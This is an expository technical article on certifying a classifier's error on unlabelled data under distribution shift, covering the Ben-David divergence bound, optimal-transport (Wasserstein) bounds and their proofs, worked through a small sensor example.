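# Bounding a model's error on unlabelled data with optimal transport: when label-free evaluation under distribution shift can be trusted

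## The problem, the vocabulary and a small worked example

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Developers measure its error rate by running it on examples whose correct classes, or labels, they already know. The error rate stays about the same in later use if the new examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same inputs turn up equally often and with the same labels. Often the distribution changes, for example because the model moves to another hospital or winter comes. This is called distribution shift, and developers may have no labels for the new data with which to measure the error again. Theorists have proved upper limits on the error after a shift. Most of these limits start from the error on the old data and add a measure of how far apart the old and new data are. One family of theorems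 takes this measure from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one heap of mass into the shape of another with the least total movement. An older family, which goes back to the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, uses a divergence between the two sets of inputs instead.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a typical case in which a pneumonia detector is trained in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the deployed model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have, and the model's error depends on how they changed. If an outbreak has begun and the flags are right, the error is close to zero. If the true rate is still 0.1% and, say, a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, at least 4.9% of patients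 are falsely flagged. If more than 5% of patients have pneumonia, as Lipton and colleagues suspect because the model was trained when the disease was rare, the error consists of missed cases. Without diagnoses, the January X-rays are consistent with all three explanations.

Some terms make the problem exact. The source is the distribution with labelled data on which someone tested the model. The target is the distribution it meets in deployment, where only inputs are visible. Each has a joint distribution, of inputs together with their labels, and an input distribution, of the features alone, which mathematicians call the marginal. The classifier h stays fixed, and the quantity to bound is its target error, the share of target examples that it misclassifies:

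target error = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) from the target.

Much of the theory comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, the study of how to train a model for a target without labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work. Evaluating a finished model is a narrower task, and the results carry over because a theorem that holds for every classifier in a class also holds for the finished one.

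### Certificates and estimates

Bounding the model's error on the source is routine. Suppose the model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 labelled source examples that were not used to train it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, then puts the true source error below 0.05 + 0.048 = 0.098 with 99% probability. This means that if we repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 examples and computed the bound from each, the true error would exceed the bound for at most 1% of samples.

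A certificate for the target is likewise an upper bound on the target error that holds with a stated probability and uses only source data, unlabelled target data and declared assumptions. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, require any practical guarantee to meet this standard. The stated probability accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not for the chance that an assumption is false.

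An estimate is meant to be close to the target error but is not guaranteed to lie above it. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the task as predicting a trained classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a common method, which is to record the model's true accuracy on several labelled data sets, summarise how far each set lies from the training data, and fit a function that predicts accuracy from the summary. The function can then estimate accuracy on a new unlabelled set, and users can check the estimate once they have labels.

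Some methods only rank models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models across three shifts between hospitals, and the rank correlation with their true performance reaches 0.943. Such a ranking helps someone choose a model, but even a perfect one doesn't show how often that model is wrong. The paper calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem in itself.

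*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compares bounds with estimates by reporting coverage, the share of shifted data sets on which the predicted error is at least as large as the true error. Suppose a model's true errors on two shifted data sets are 0.10 and 0.40. A method that predicts 0.15 and 0.35 is off by 0.05 each time, but its coverage is one half because it underestimates the error on the harder shift, where the user most needs the warning. A method that predicts 0.30 and 0.60 is off by 0.20 each time and has a coverage of 1.

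A method that always answers 1 also has full coverage, but it is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1. An upper bound of 1 or more is called vacuous because it rules nothing out. Rosenfeld and Garg criticise earlier methods for giving either bounds that were vacuous in practice or estimates that were accurate on average but far too low for a sizeable fraction of shifts. High coverage on a benchmark does not turn an estimate into a certificate, because coverage is measured on past shifts. Anyone who relies on it assumes, usually without saying so, that the next shift will resemble those.

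A bound can also fail because it contains a non-estimable term. Redko and colleagues mark most of the bounds in their overview as having one. Such a bound may be a valid theorem, but it yields a certificate only if someone assumes a value for that term.

### How the data can shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Each standard kind of shift holds one factor of the joint distribution fixed and lets the other change. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts out the field's many names for these shifts and gives small examples with a single feature.

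Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input does not. In the example of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and the test inputs around −1 and 1. In both sets, the probability of class 1 rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as the input x passes zero.

Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the example, the two clusters, one for each class, stay at −2 and 2, while class 1 grows from 50% to 70% of the data.

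The rule that links inputs to labels can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which the same authors call concept shift. In their illustration, class 1 becomes likely only in a band around zero, so inputs far to the right, which were almost certainly class 1 before, now belong to class 0. They also mention shifts in which both the inputs and the rule change, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve.

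Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends on how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate covariate shift with problems where the features determine the class, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift with problems where the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Lipton and colleagues consider the case where cough is the pneumonia detector's only feature. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.9%. When 5% have it, the probability is 32%. P(y | x) has risen more than thirtyfold for coughing patients, although P(x | y) has not changed. An evaluator who assumed covariate shift would wrongly treat P(y | x) as fixed.

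*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as arguably the most popular assumptions in the field, because they are intuitive and keep the computations manageable. It also reports the criticism that neither assumption alone is enough for common adaptation tasks.

Another condition, overlap, means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Overlap concerns only the inputs, which can be observed. Breitholtz and Johansson's main assumption also includes covariate shift, which they concede nobody can verify statistically because it concerns labels that nobody has seen.

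Covariate shift assumes a fixed P(y | x), but as Lu and colleagues remark, we can infer little from this about an x outside the range of the training data. Without overlap between source and target inputs, the assumption is of little use. Chen and Xia (2026) formalise this problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Source data determine P(y | x) only where the source has some probability, so any value is equally correct at an input the source never produces. The average difference between the source and target rules over such inputs can therefore be anything, and the usual definition of a changed rule fails.

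### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport compares two distributions by how far mass has to travel to turn one into the other. It works even when the distributions do not overlap. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) count this as an advantage in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, because many other divergences are undefined unless the two distributions share a common range. Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781 as one of moving soil. Leonid Kantorovich later allowed the mass at one spot to be split among several destinations, which turned the problem into filling in a table of how much mass moves from each source to each destination. Peyré (2025) sets out the theory in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*.

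A small transport problem can be solved by hand. One unit of mass starts with 0.7 at position 0 and 0.3 at position 1. It must be moved so that 0.4 is at position 0 and 0.6 is at position 2.

| | to 0 | to 2 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 0** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **from 1** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **total** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each cell holds the mass moved from its row's position to its column's position. Any table of non-negative numbers with these row and column totals is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the mass of two distributions without changing either. Because the totals are fixed, one cell of a two-by-two table determines the other three. If the top left cell holds t, the others must hold 0.7 − t, 0.4 − t and t − 0.1. None of these can be negative, so t can range from 0.1 to 0.4.

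Moving mass costs the amount times the distance. The distances are 0 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, so the total is

0 · t + 2(0.7 − t) + 1(0.4 − t) + 1(t − 0.1) = 1.7 − 2t.

The cost falls as t grows, so it is lowest, at 0.9, when t takes its largest permitted value, 0.4. The table above shows this coupling. Splitting the mass from each position between the two destinations in proportion to their totals gives t = 0.28 and a cost of 1.14. The worst coupling has a cost of 1.5.

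The Wasserstein distance W1 is the lowest average cost of moving one distribution onto another, over all couplings. For mass P(i, j) travelling from position x(i) to position y(j),

W1 = min over couplings P of Σ P(i, j) · |x(i) − y(j)|,

which is 0.9 here. Peyré gives a shortcut for positions on a line: W1 is the area between the two cumulative functions, which record how much mass lies at or to the left of each point. In the example they differ by 0.3 between 0 and 1 and by 0.6 between 1 and 2, and the areas add up to 0.9. For two samples of equal size with equal weights, the best coupling is simply a one-to-one matching of points.

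W1 has the units of the inputs. Converting a length and the model's threshold from metres to centimetres multiplies W1 by a hundred but doesn't change any predictions. We therefore can't draw conclusions about error rates from a W1 of 0.4 alone.

The same construction works for joint distributions if the cost of pairing two examples also includes a penalty for different labels. Courty and colleagues define such a cost as a weighted distance between the inputs plus a loss between the labels. But filling in the table of costs requires the target labels, which are unavailable in practice.

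### One model, three targets

The example model reads a single number and predicts class 1 if it is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. The source has two equally frequent inputs, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, and the model classifies both correctly. The test cases are three targets, each also with two equally frequent inputs.

| | Inputs | True labels | Predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
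| **Source** | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| **Target A** | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| **Target B** | 0.4 and 1.4 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| **Target C** | −0.6 and 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

The example could describe a sensor that inspects machine parts and reads 0 for a sound part and 1 for a cracked one. In target A, the sensor has drifted and reads 0.4 too high, which causes no errors. In target C, it reads 0.6 too low, so cracked parts fall below the threshold. In target B, a new sensor has the opposite polarity and reads 1.4 minus the old value, so the model passes every cracked part and rejects every sound one.

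Half the parts are cracked in all four cases, so the class frequencies never change. The readings within each class do change, so none of the targets is a case of label shift. The source and targets don't overlap, because the source never produces readings of 0.4, 1.4 or −0.6. Without overlap, the covariate-shift condition doesn't constrain the targets. For example, A and B meet it equally well because the source doesn't determine the label probability at 0.4.

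A and B also have identical unlabelled data, so a method that uses only source data and target inputs returns the same answer for both, however large the samples. Telling them apart requires a further assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for label-free rules in general.

The distance between the source inputs and those of A and B takes one more table. Let t be the mass that goes from 0 to 0.4. All row and column totals are 0.5, so t also goes from 1 to 1.4, while 0.5 − t goes from 0 to 1.4 and another 0.5 − t from 1 to 0.4. The average cost is

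0.4t + 1.4(0.5 − t) + 0.6(0.5 − t) + 0.4t = 1 − 1.2t.

At the largest possible t, 0.5, every input moves 0.4 to the right, so W1 is 0.4. Because the calculation uses no labels, this distance is the same for target A, where the model makes no mistakes, and target B, where it is always wrong.

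## Proofs: the Ben-David bound and its divergence term

To distinguish target A from target B, a bound needs something besides the source data and the target inputs. In the oldest family of bounds, this is a single number, λ*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ*.

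The class H is a set of classifiers that the evaluator chooses in advance, such as all thresholds on a sensor reading. The HΔH-divergence d is twice the largest gap between source and target in how often two members of H disagree:

d = 2 · max over g, g′ in H of |Pr_source[g(x) ≠ g′(x)] − Pr_target[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]|.

The ideal joint error λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves. The theorem assumes neither covariate shift nor overlap.

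### The proof

Let h* be the member of H whose source and target errors sum to λ*. The proof compares h with h* instead of with the unknown target labels.

1. If h misclassifies a target example, then either h* misclassifies it too or h and h* disagree on it. So target error(h) ≤ target error(h*) + target disagreement(h, h*).
2. Both classifiers belong to H, so their rates of disagreement on source and target differ by at most ½ d. So target disagreement(h, h*) ≤ source disagreement(h, h*) + ½ d.
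3. If h and h* disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong. So source disagreement(h, h*) ≤ source error(h) + source error(h*).

Combining these inequalities bounds the target error of h by the sum of its source error, half the divergence and λ*, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. The step from source to target needs no labels because it only compares the predictions of two classifiers with each other.

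In *Lecture 2*, Feng and Tian (2024) start the same derivation from an arbitrary member of H and choose h* only at the end, because h* leaves the smallest remainder. They also try the classifier with the lowest target error. The result is easier to interpret, but its remainder still depends on target labels.

### The sensor example with threshold classifiers

Let H be the set of all classifiers that predict class 1 when the reading is at or above a fixed threshold. The example model is the one with threshold 0.5. Two classifiers in H disagree exactly on the readings between their thresholds, so half the divergence is the largest difference, over all intervals, between the share of source readings and the share of target readings in the interval.

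The target readings in both A and B are 0.4 and 1.4, which alternate along the line with the source readings 0 and 1. A short interval around 0 contains half of the source and none of the target, a gap of 0.5. No interval gives a larger gap, because any interval that contains both source readings also contains the target reading between them. Half the divergence is therefore 0.5 for A and B, and also for C, whose readings alternate with the source readings too.

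The labels affect only λ*. In case A, the threshold 0.5 classifies source and target perfectly, so λ* is 0. In case B, the best threshold lies between 0 and 0.4. It classifies the whole source correctly but assigns both target readings to class 1, which is wrong for 1.4, so λ* is 0.5.

| | Source error | ½ d | λ* | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
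| **Target B** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Target C** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound is exact for B and C. It is 0.5 too high for A, but no proof could lower it using the same information. A threshold of 0.2 gives the same labels as the model on the whole source but a different label for the target reading of 0.4. If 0.2 were the correct threshold, the unlabelled data would be the same and λ* would still be 0, but the model would be wrong on half the target.

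An evaluator without target labels cannot fill in the λ* column. If the evaluator assumes that λ* is 0, the bound is 0.5 for both A and B, but the true target error for B is higher than 0.5.

A richer class makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it can also increase the divergence. Suppose H contains every classifier that predicts class 1 inside some interval and class 0 outside it. The interval from 0.4 to 1 labels both the source and target B perfectly, so λ* is 0. But two classifiers in H can now disagree on 0 and 1 while agreeing on 0.4 and 1.4. Half the divergence therefore rises to 1, and the bound is vacuous for both A and B.

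### Estimating the divergence

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses the largest gap between source and target over all possible sets of inputs. No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of that gap for arbitrary distributions, and it is needlessly large, since only sets on which classifiers in H can err matter. Restricting the maximum to disagreements within H deals with both problems. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m unlabelled examples from each distribution,

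target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ*.

Here d̂ is the divergence between the two samples, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. For the thresholds in the sensor example, v is 1, so with 10,000 examples in each sample and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds 0.20.

For richer classes the term quickly becomes too large to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 features (v = 1,601) and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews the term is about 9.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 98 million reviews of each type. They acknowledge having far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and use the theory to compare shifts instead.

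Even for fixed samples, someone has to find the pair of classifiers with the largest gap. The usual method turns this into a classification problem. The evaluator pools equal numbers of source and target inputs, labels each by its origin and trains a domain classifier to tell them apart. If the lowest possible error on this task is e, then

d̂ = 2(1 − 2e).

Guessing gives e = 0.5 and a divergence of 0, while perfect separation gives the maximum of 2. In the sensor example, the best interval labels the reading 0 as source and misses only the reading 1. So e is 0.25, d̂ is 1 and half of d̂ is 0.5, as before.

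The formula is exact only if the search covers every pattern of disagreement between two members of H and finds the one with the lowest error. In practice, people train a single classifier from H and stop when it is reasonably good. Both shortcuts can only raise e and so lower the computed divergence. The result is therefore a lower limit on the divergence, but a certificate needs an upper limit. For target C, if the trained domain classifier does no better than guessing, the computed divergence is 0. Since λ* is 0 for C, the computed bound is then 0 too, although the model is wrong on half the target.

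More computing power doesn't reliably solve this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) that even approximating the error of the best linear separator is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They minimise a smoother substitute for the error and warn that the result is not a valid upper bound. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues give what they describe as the first proof that computing the maximum over pairs is hard in general, in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024).

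The approximation is still useful for diagnosis when read alongside other evidence. The 2006 paper trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features.

| Features | Source training loss | Approximate divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| **Random projection** | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
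| **Structural correspondence learning** | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With the original three million features, the domain classifier distinguished financial from biomedical text with an error of about 5%. Random projection, which compresses the features without regard to their meaning, made the two domains almost as hard to distinguish as structural correspondence learning did, a method that identifies words with similar roles in both kinds of text. But random projection also destroyed information needed to label words, and its target error was more than twice that of structural correspondence learning. The two representations with the smallest divergences therefore had the lowest and highest target errors.

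### The ideal joint error

Estimating λ* requires the target error of h*, which requires target labels. With enough target labels, we could measure the error of h directly and would not need the bound.

The usual response is to argue that λ* is small. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible for the product reviews because a classifier that gives positive weight to every positive word and negative weight to every negative one would probably work well for all products. The argument is reasonable for reviews, but it relies on knowledge of language, not on the data.

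In ordinary learning, a badly chosen class H produces high error on the training sample. Under distribution shift it may not, because a labelling rule can match some member of H on the source and be far from all of H on the target. The 2006 paper acknowledges this but expresses the belief that such cases do not occur in realistic problems when H is sufficiently rich. A sensor with reversed polarity is an ordinary counterexample when H consists of thresholds, and the interval classifiers show that a richer H can loosen the bound.

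λ* also makes the bound loose when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose source and target are identical and the best classifier in H has an error of 5%. Its two errors add up to λ* = 0.10, so the bound on its target error is 0.15, three times the truth.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ* with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Under covariate shift this difference is zero, and an evaluator can estimate the remaining terms. However, the bound also requires the labelling rules to belong to H, because the lemma behind it compares pairs of functions in H. If H contains only threshold classifiers, Target B meets the covariate-shift condition but not this one, because the rule that labels both source and target correctly is an interval. The formula would give 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, while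 the true error is 1, and an evaluator cannot detect this from source data.

### Features that hide the difference

Developers can't observe λ*, so many adaptation methods train a network to reduce the other two terms, the source error and the divergence. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) justifies this approach with an early version of the bound. The network learns features that predict the source labels but don't let a domain classifier tell source from target. If the source error is low, the target error should then be low too.

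Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which it does not. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so λ* is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the divergence 0. But every point now has opposite labels in source and target, so any classifier is wrong about it in exactly one of them. Source and target error therefore add up to 1 for every classifier, and λ* rises from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds, but a classifier with no source error now has a target error of 1.

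The same can happen with the sensor if an engineer notices that the target readings are 0.4 too high and subtracts 0.4 from each. The inputs of A and B now match the source exactly, so the divergence falls to 0. For A, λ* stays at 0 and the bound drops from 0.5 to the true error of 0. For B, λ* doubles to 1. Anyone who still assumes that λ* is 0 now certifies an error of 0 for B, even though B is always wrong. This is worse than the false bound of 0.5 from the raw readings.

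*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that requiring classifiers to use only certain features generally lowers the divergence and raises λ*. The requirement leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the divergence cannot increase, because it is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and λ* cannot decrease, because it is a minimum.

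They also give an example in which covariate shift holds and a perfect set of features exists. Inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label depends only on whether the vertical coordinate is positive. The source covers the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target covers the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in source and target. Each also predicts the source labels perfectly, because a source point is in the upper half exactly when it is in the left half. On the target, a classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is always right, and one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. A developer with only source labels and unlabelled target data cannot tell which of the two classifiers they have.

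If the class frequencies differ but the features have the same distribution in source and target, a classifier with no source error must make errors on the target. Suppose half the source and 90% of the target belong to class 1. The classifier predicts class 1 for half the source, and therefore for half the target, so it misclassifies at least 40% of target examples. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors, which also covers imperfect alignment and nonzero source error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that, with perfect alignment and no source error, this bound makes the target error at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class frequencies, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. In this example the bound is only about 7%, which is valid but far below the 40% derived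 directly.

Experiments with handwritten and photographed digits fit this account. When Zhao and colleagues trained such networks on pairs of data sets with different class frequencies, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. As Johansson and colleagues removed more digit classes from the target, the aligned networks got steadily worse, even where training on the source alone should have worked well.

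Alignment can also help. On digits pasted over photographs, they report that earlier work used unlabelled target data to raise target accuracy from above 55% to above 80%. In their own tests, a classifier refitted with target labels on the aligned features did almost as well as one trained entirely on the target, so the features had kept most of the information needed to classify it. This doesn't show that λ* was small, because λ* is small only if a single classifier works well on both source and target. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a classifier refitted to the aligned target would be perfect, but λ* would still be 1.

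### Refinements of the divergence

Later versions make the divergence more general, smaller or easier to compute. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the discrepancy distance, which replaces the rate of disagreement with the average of any suitable loss, so the theory also covers predicting continuous quantities. For classification error, it equals half the HΔH-divergence. Its sampling term uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well H can fit random labels on the actual sample and usually gives tighter bounds than the VC dimension.

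The accompanying bound also compares h with the best source classifier instead of adding up their errors. In the case without shift, where the best classifier has an error of 5%, it gives 0.05 instead of 0.15. Redko and colleagues explain that it isn't always the smaller of the two bounds. Its last term still contains the target error of the best target classifier.

The original maximum is taken over every pair of classifiers in H, but an evaluator cares about only one model. The disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues (2019) fixes that model and searches only for a second classifier that disagrees with it. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the resulting bound as tighter. A margin version extends the idea to classifiers that output a score for each class, which brings the theory closer to how people train networks. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound also fixes the model and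 searches for a single critic.

Fixing the model also makes some exact tests feasible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues restrict the second classifier to a neighbourhood of the first and test whether their disagreement grows on the target. For certain classes and source distributions, their tests run in polynomial time and come with a proof, so they avoid the problem of the incomplete search. A small neighbourhood makes testing easier, but it must contain the true labelling rule. If some member of the class labels both source and target perfectly, an accepted model has provably low target error. Otherwise the guarantee is relative to λ*.

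Another line of work replaces the gap in disagreement with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures based on the ratio between two probabilities. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Acuna and colleagues proposed such a framework in 2021, and *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) corrected it. The 2021 measure contained an absolute value that could exaggerate the shift. The training algorithm omitted the absolute value, so the theory did not cover the method that worked in practice. A lemma meant to show that the measure stays below the true f-divergence was also wrong.

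Wang and Mao's f-domain discrepancy drops the absolute value and adds a scaling factor. It never exceeds the full f-divergence, and for the KL version, written D, they prove

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + √(2D) + λ*.

The square root makes the sampling error shrink slowly as data accumulate. The paper also proves a version of the bound that avoids this by considering only classifiers with low source error. But if the cut-off is too strict, it excludes h*, and the remaining classifiers may have a higher joint error than λ*. Methods based on the new measure beat the earlier algorithm on three standard adaptation benchmarks.

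The KL version can give a worse bound than the original when source and target don't overlap. For target A, the threshold 0.2 agrees with the model on every source reading and disagrees on half the target readings. This makes D infinite, whereas half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5. The KL version also still contains λ*, and Wang and Mao note that even the sample version of λ* is impossible to compute without target labels.

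## Proofs: transport between input distributions

If the sensor in target A had drifted by 0.01 instead of 0.4, half the HΔH-divergence would still be 0.5, because the source and target readings would still alternate, but W1 would fall from 0.4 to 0.01. To turn W1 into a bound on errors, we need a limit on how fast the model's output can change with its input.

Lipschitz continuity provides that limit. A function h is K-Lipschitz if

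|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ K · |x − x′| for every pair of inputs,

so K is its steepest slope. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 jumps at its threshold, and no finite K describes a jump. The theory therefore works with the score behind the prediction, a number between 0 and 1, where a score of 0.5 or more means class 1. It measures error as the average gap between the score and the label. A misclassified example has a gap of at least 0.5, so the share of misclassified examples is at most twice this score error.

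Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved that if H contains only K-Lipschitz scores, then every h in H satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + 2K · W1 + λ*.

W1 compares the two input distributions. All errors here are score errors, including the two that make up λ*.

### The proof

The proof relies on Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which describes W1 without mentioning couplings:

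W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz functions φ of (average of φ under P − average of φ under Q).

If a coupling moves an input by a distance c, a 1-Lipschitz φ changes by at most c, so the averages of φ can't differ by more than the average distance the coupling moves inputs. The harder part of the proof is showing that some φ reaches the limit set by the best coupling. For φ(x) = x, the average is 0.5 on the source and 0.9 on target A, so no coupling between them can move inputs by less than 0.4 on average.

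The rest follows Ben-David and colleagues' proof, with gaps between scores in place of disagreements.

1. If h and h′ are K-Lipschitz, the gap |h(x) − h′(x)| is 2K-Lipschitz, because each score can change by K per unit of distance.
2. By duality, the average gap between h and h′ is therefore at most 2K · W1 larger on the target than on the source.
3. Take h* as h′, where h* is again the member of H with the lowest joint error. The penalty 2K · W1 then replaces ½ d, and the other steps of the proof carry over.

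*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) had already proved a version without the factor 2K. It measures distances in the feature space of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and assumes that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in that space. This norm replaces the slope in the bound, so if it is at most M, the penalty becomes M · W1. The proof first derives a bound using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the average features of source and target, and then replaces that distance with W1, which is never smaller. Under the same kernel assumptions, omitting the replacement gives a bound that is at least as tight.

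### What the slope costs

Suppose the sensor's score rises from 0 at a reading of 0.3 to 1 at a reading of 0.7. The predictions are the same as before, and K is 2.5. For target A, the penalty is 2 · 2.5 · 0.4 = 2, so the bound is vacuous.

No value of K brings the bound below 1, even if the slope is gentler. If the score equals the reading between 0 and 1, then K is 1 and the penalty falls to 0.8. But no score with slope 1 can be 0 at 0.4, as target A requires, and 1 at 1, as the source requires. The best such score gives a λ* of 0.2, so the total is 1.

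With the drift of 0.01 and K = 2.5, λ* is 0 and the penalty is 0.05. The model can then misclassify at most 10% of target examples, compared with 50% under the Ben-David bound. Transport helps most in cases like this, where the source and target don't overlap but every input has moved only a little. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give the same reason for preferring transport to total variation. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs, and it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions have no inputs in common.

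Transport gives a worse bound than the HΔH-divergence when inputs move far without causing errors. If cracked parts read 101 instead of 1 and sound parts still read 0, the model makes no errors and half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, but W1 is 50. The choice of units does not affect the transport bound, because K shrinks by the same factor as W1 grows.

Steep models are the more common problem. Shen and colleagues consider the Lipschitz assumption mild because the building blocks of neural networks are Lipschitz and regularisation keeps their weights small. Kumar and colleagues object that the constant becomes extremely large for deep networks. Arithmetic supports the objection. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the limit for the whole network is their product, 1,024, and the penalty is below 1 only if W1 is below 0.0005. The network's true slope may be smaller, but a certificate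 needs a proven upper limit on it.

Shen and colleagues used W1 mainly to train networks, by learning features that bring source and target close together. On twelve pairs of Amazon product categories, their method averaged 82.4% target accuracy, against 80.7% for domain-adversarial training and 77.8% for training on the source alone. These results support W1 as a training signal but don't test the bound. Redko and colleagues warn in the 2016 paper that minimising W1 alone can raise λ*, as other ways of aligning features can.

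### Replacing λ* with a smooth labelling rule

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, try to remove λ* by assuming covariate shift. For the score error, their result reads

target error ≤ source error + K · W1.

One proposal is to compute K from the network's weights with verification software. However, the proof of the bound uses the label distribution at one input for a second input as well, and the bound is false in general.

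A model that ignores its input shows the mistake. Let the sensor model give every part a score of 0, so K is 0 and the source error is 0.5. In a new target, 10% of readings are 0 and 90% are 1, and each reading keeps its source label. Covariate shift holds, and the formula gives a bound of 0.5, but the target error is 0.9.

The missing ingredient is a limit on how fast the labels change. If the probability of class 1 is L-Lipschitz in the input, then the expected gap between score and label has a slope of at most K + L, and duality gives

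target error ≤ source error + (K + L) · W1.

In the example, W1 is 0.4. A rule that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has L = 1, so the corrected bound is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is exact.

Nobody can check L in regions where the source has no data. L must be at least 1.67 to fit the labels of target A and at least 2.5 to fit those of target B. An evaluator who assumed L = 2 would rule out target B, but even with the gentle score (K = 1), the bound for target A would be 3 · 0.4 = 1.2.

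### Estimating W1 from samples

An evaluator has only samples, and in high dimensions a sample represents its distribution poorly because mass has to cross the gaps between points. For inputs in d dimensions, with d above 2, the W1 distance between a sample of n points and its own distribution shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), multiplied by a constant that depends on how spread out the inputs are. With n = 10,000, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.40 for d = 10 and 0.98 for d = 512, a common width for the last feature layer of an image classifier. Halving the distance takes about 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many for d = 10 and about 10^154 times as many for d = 512. If the inputs lie near a surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface replaces d.

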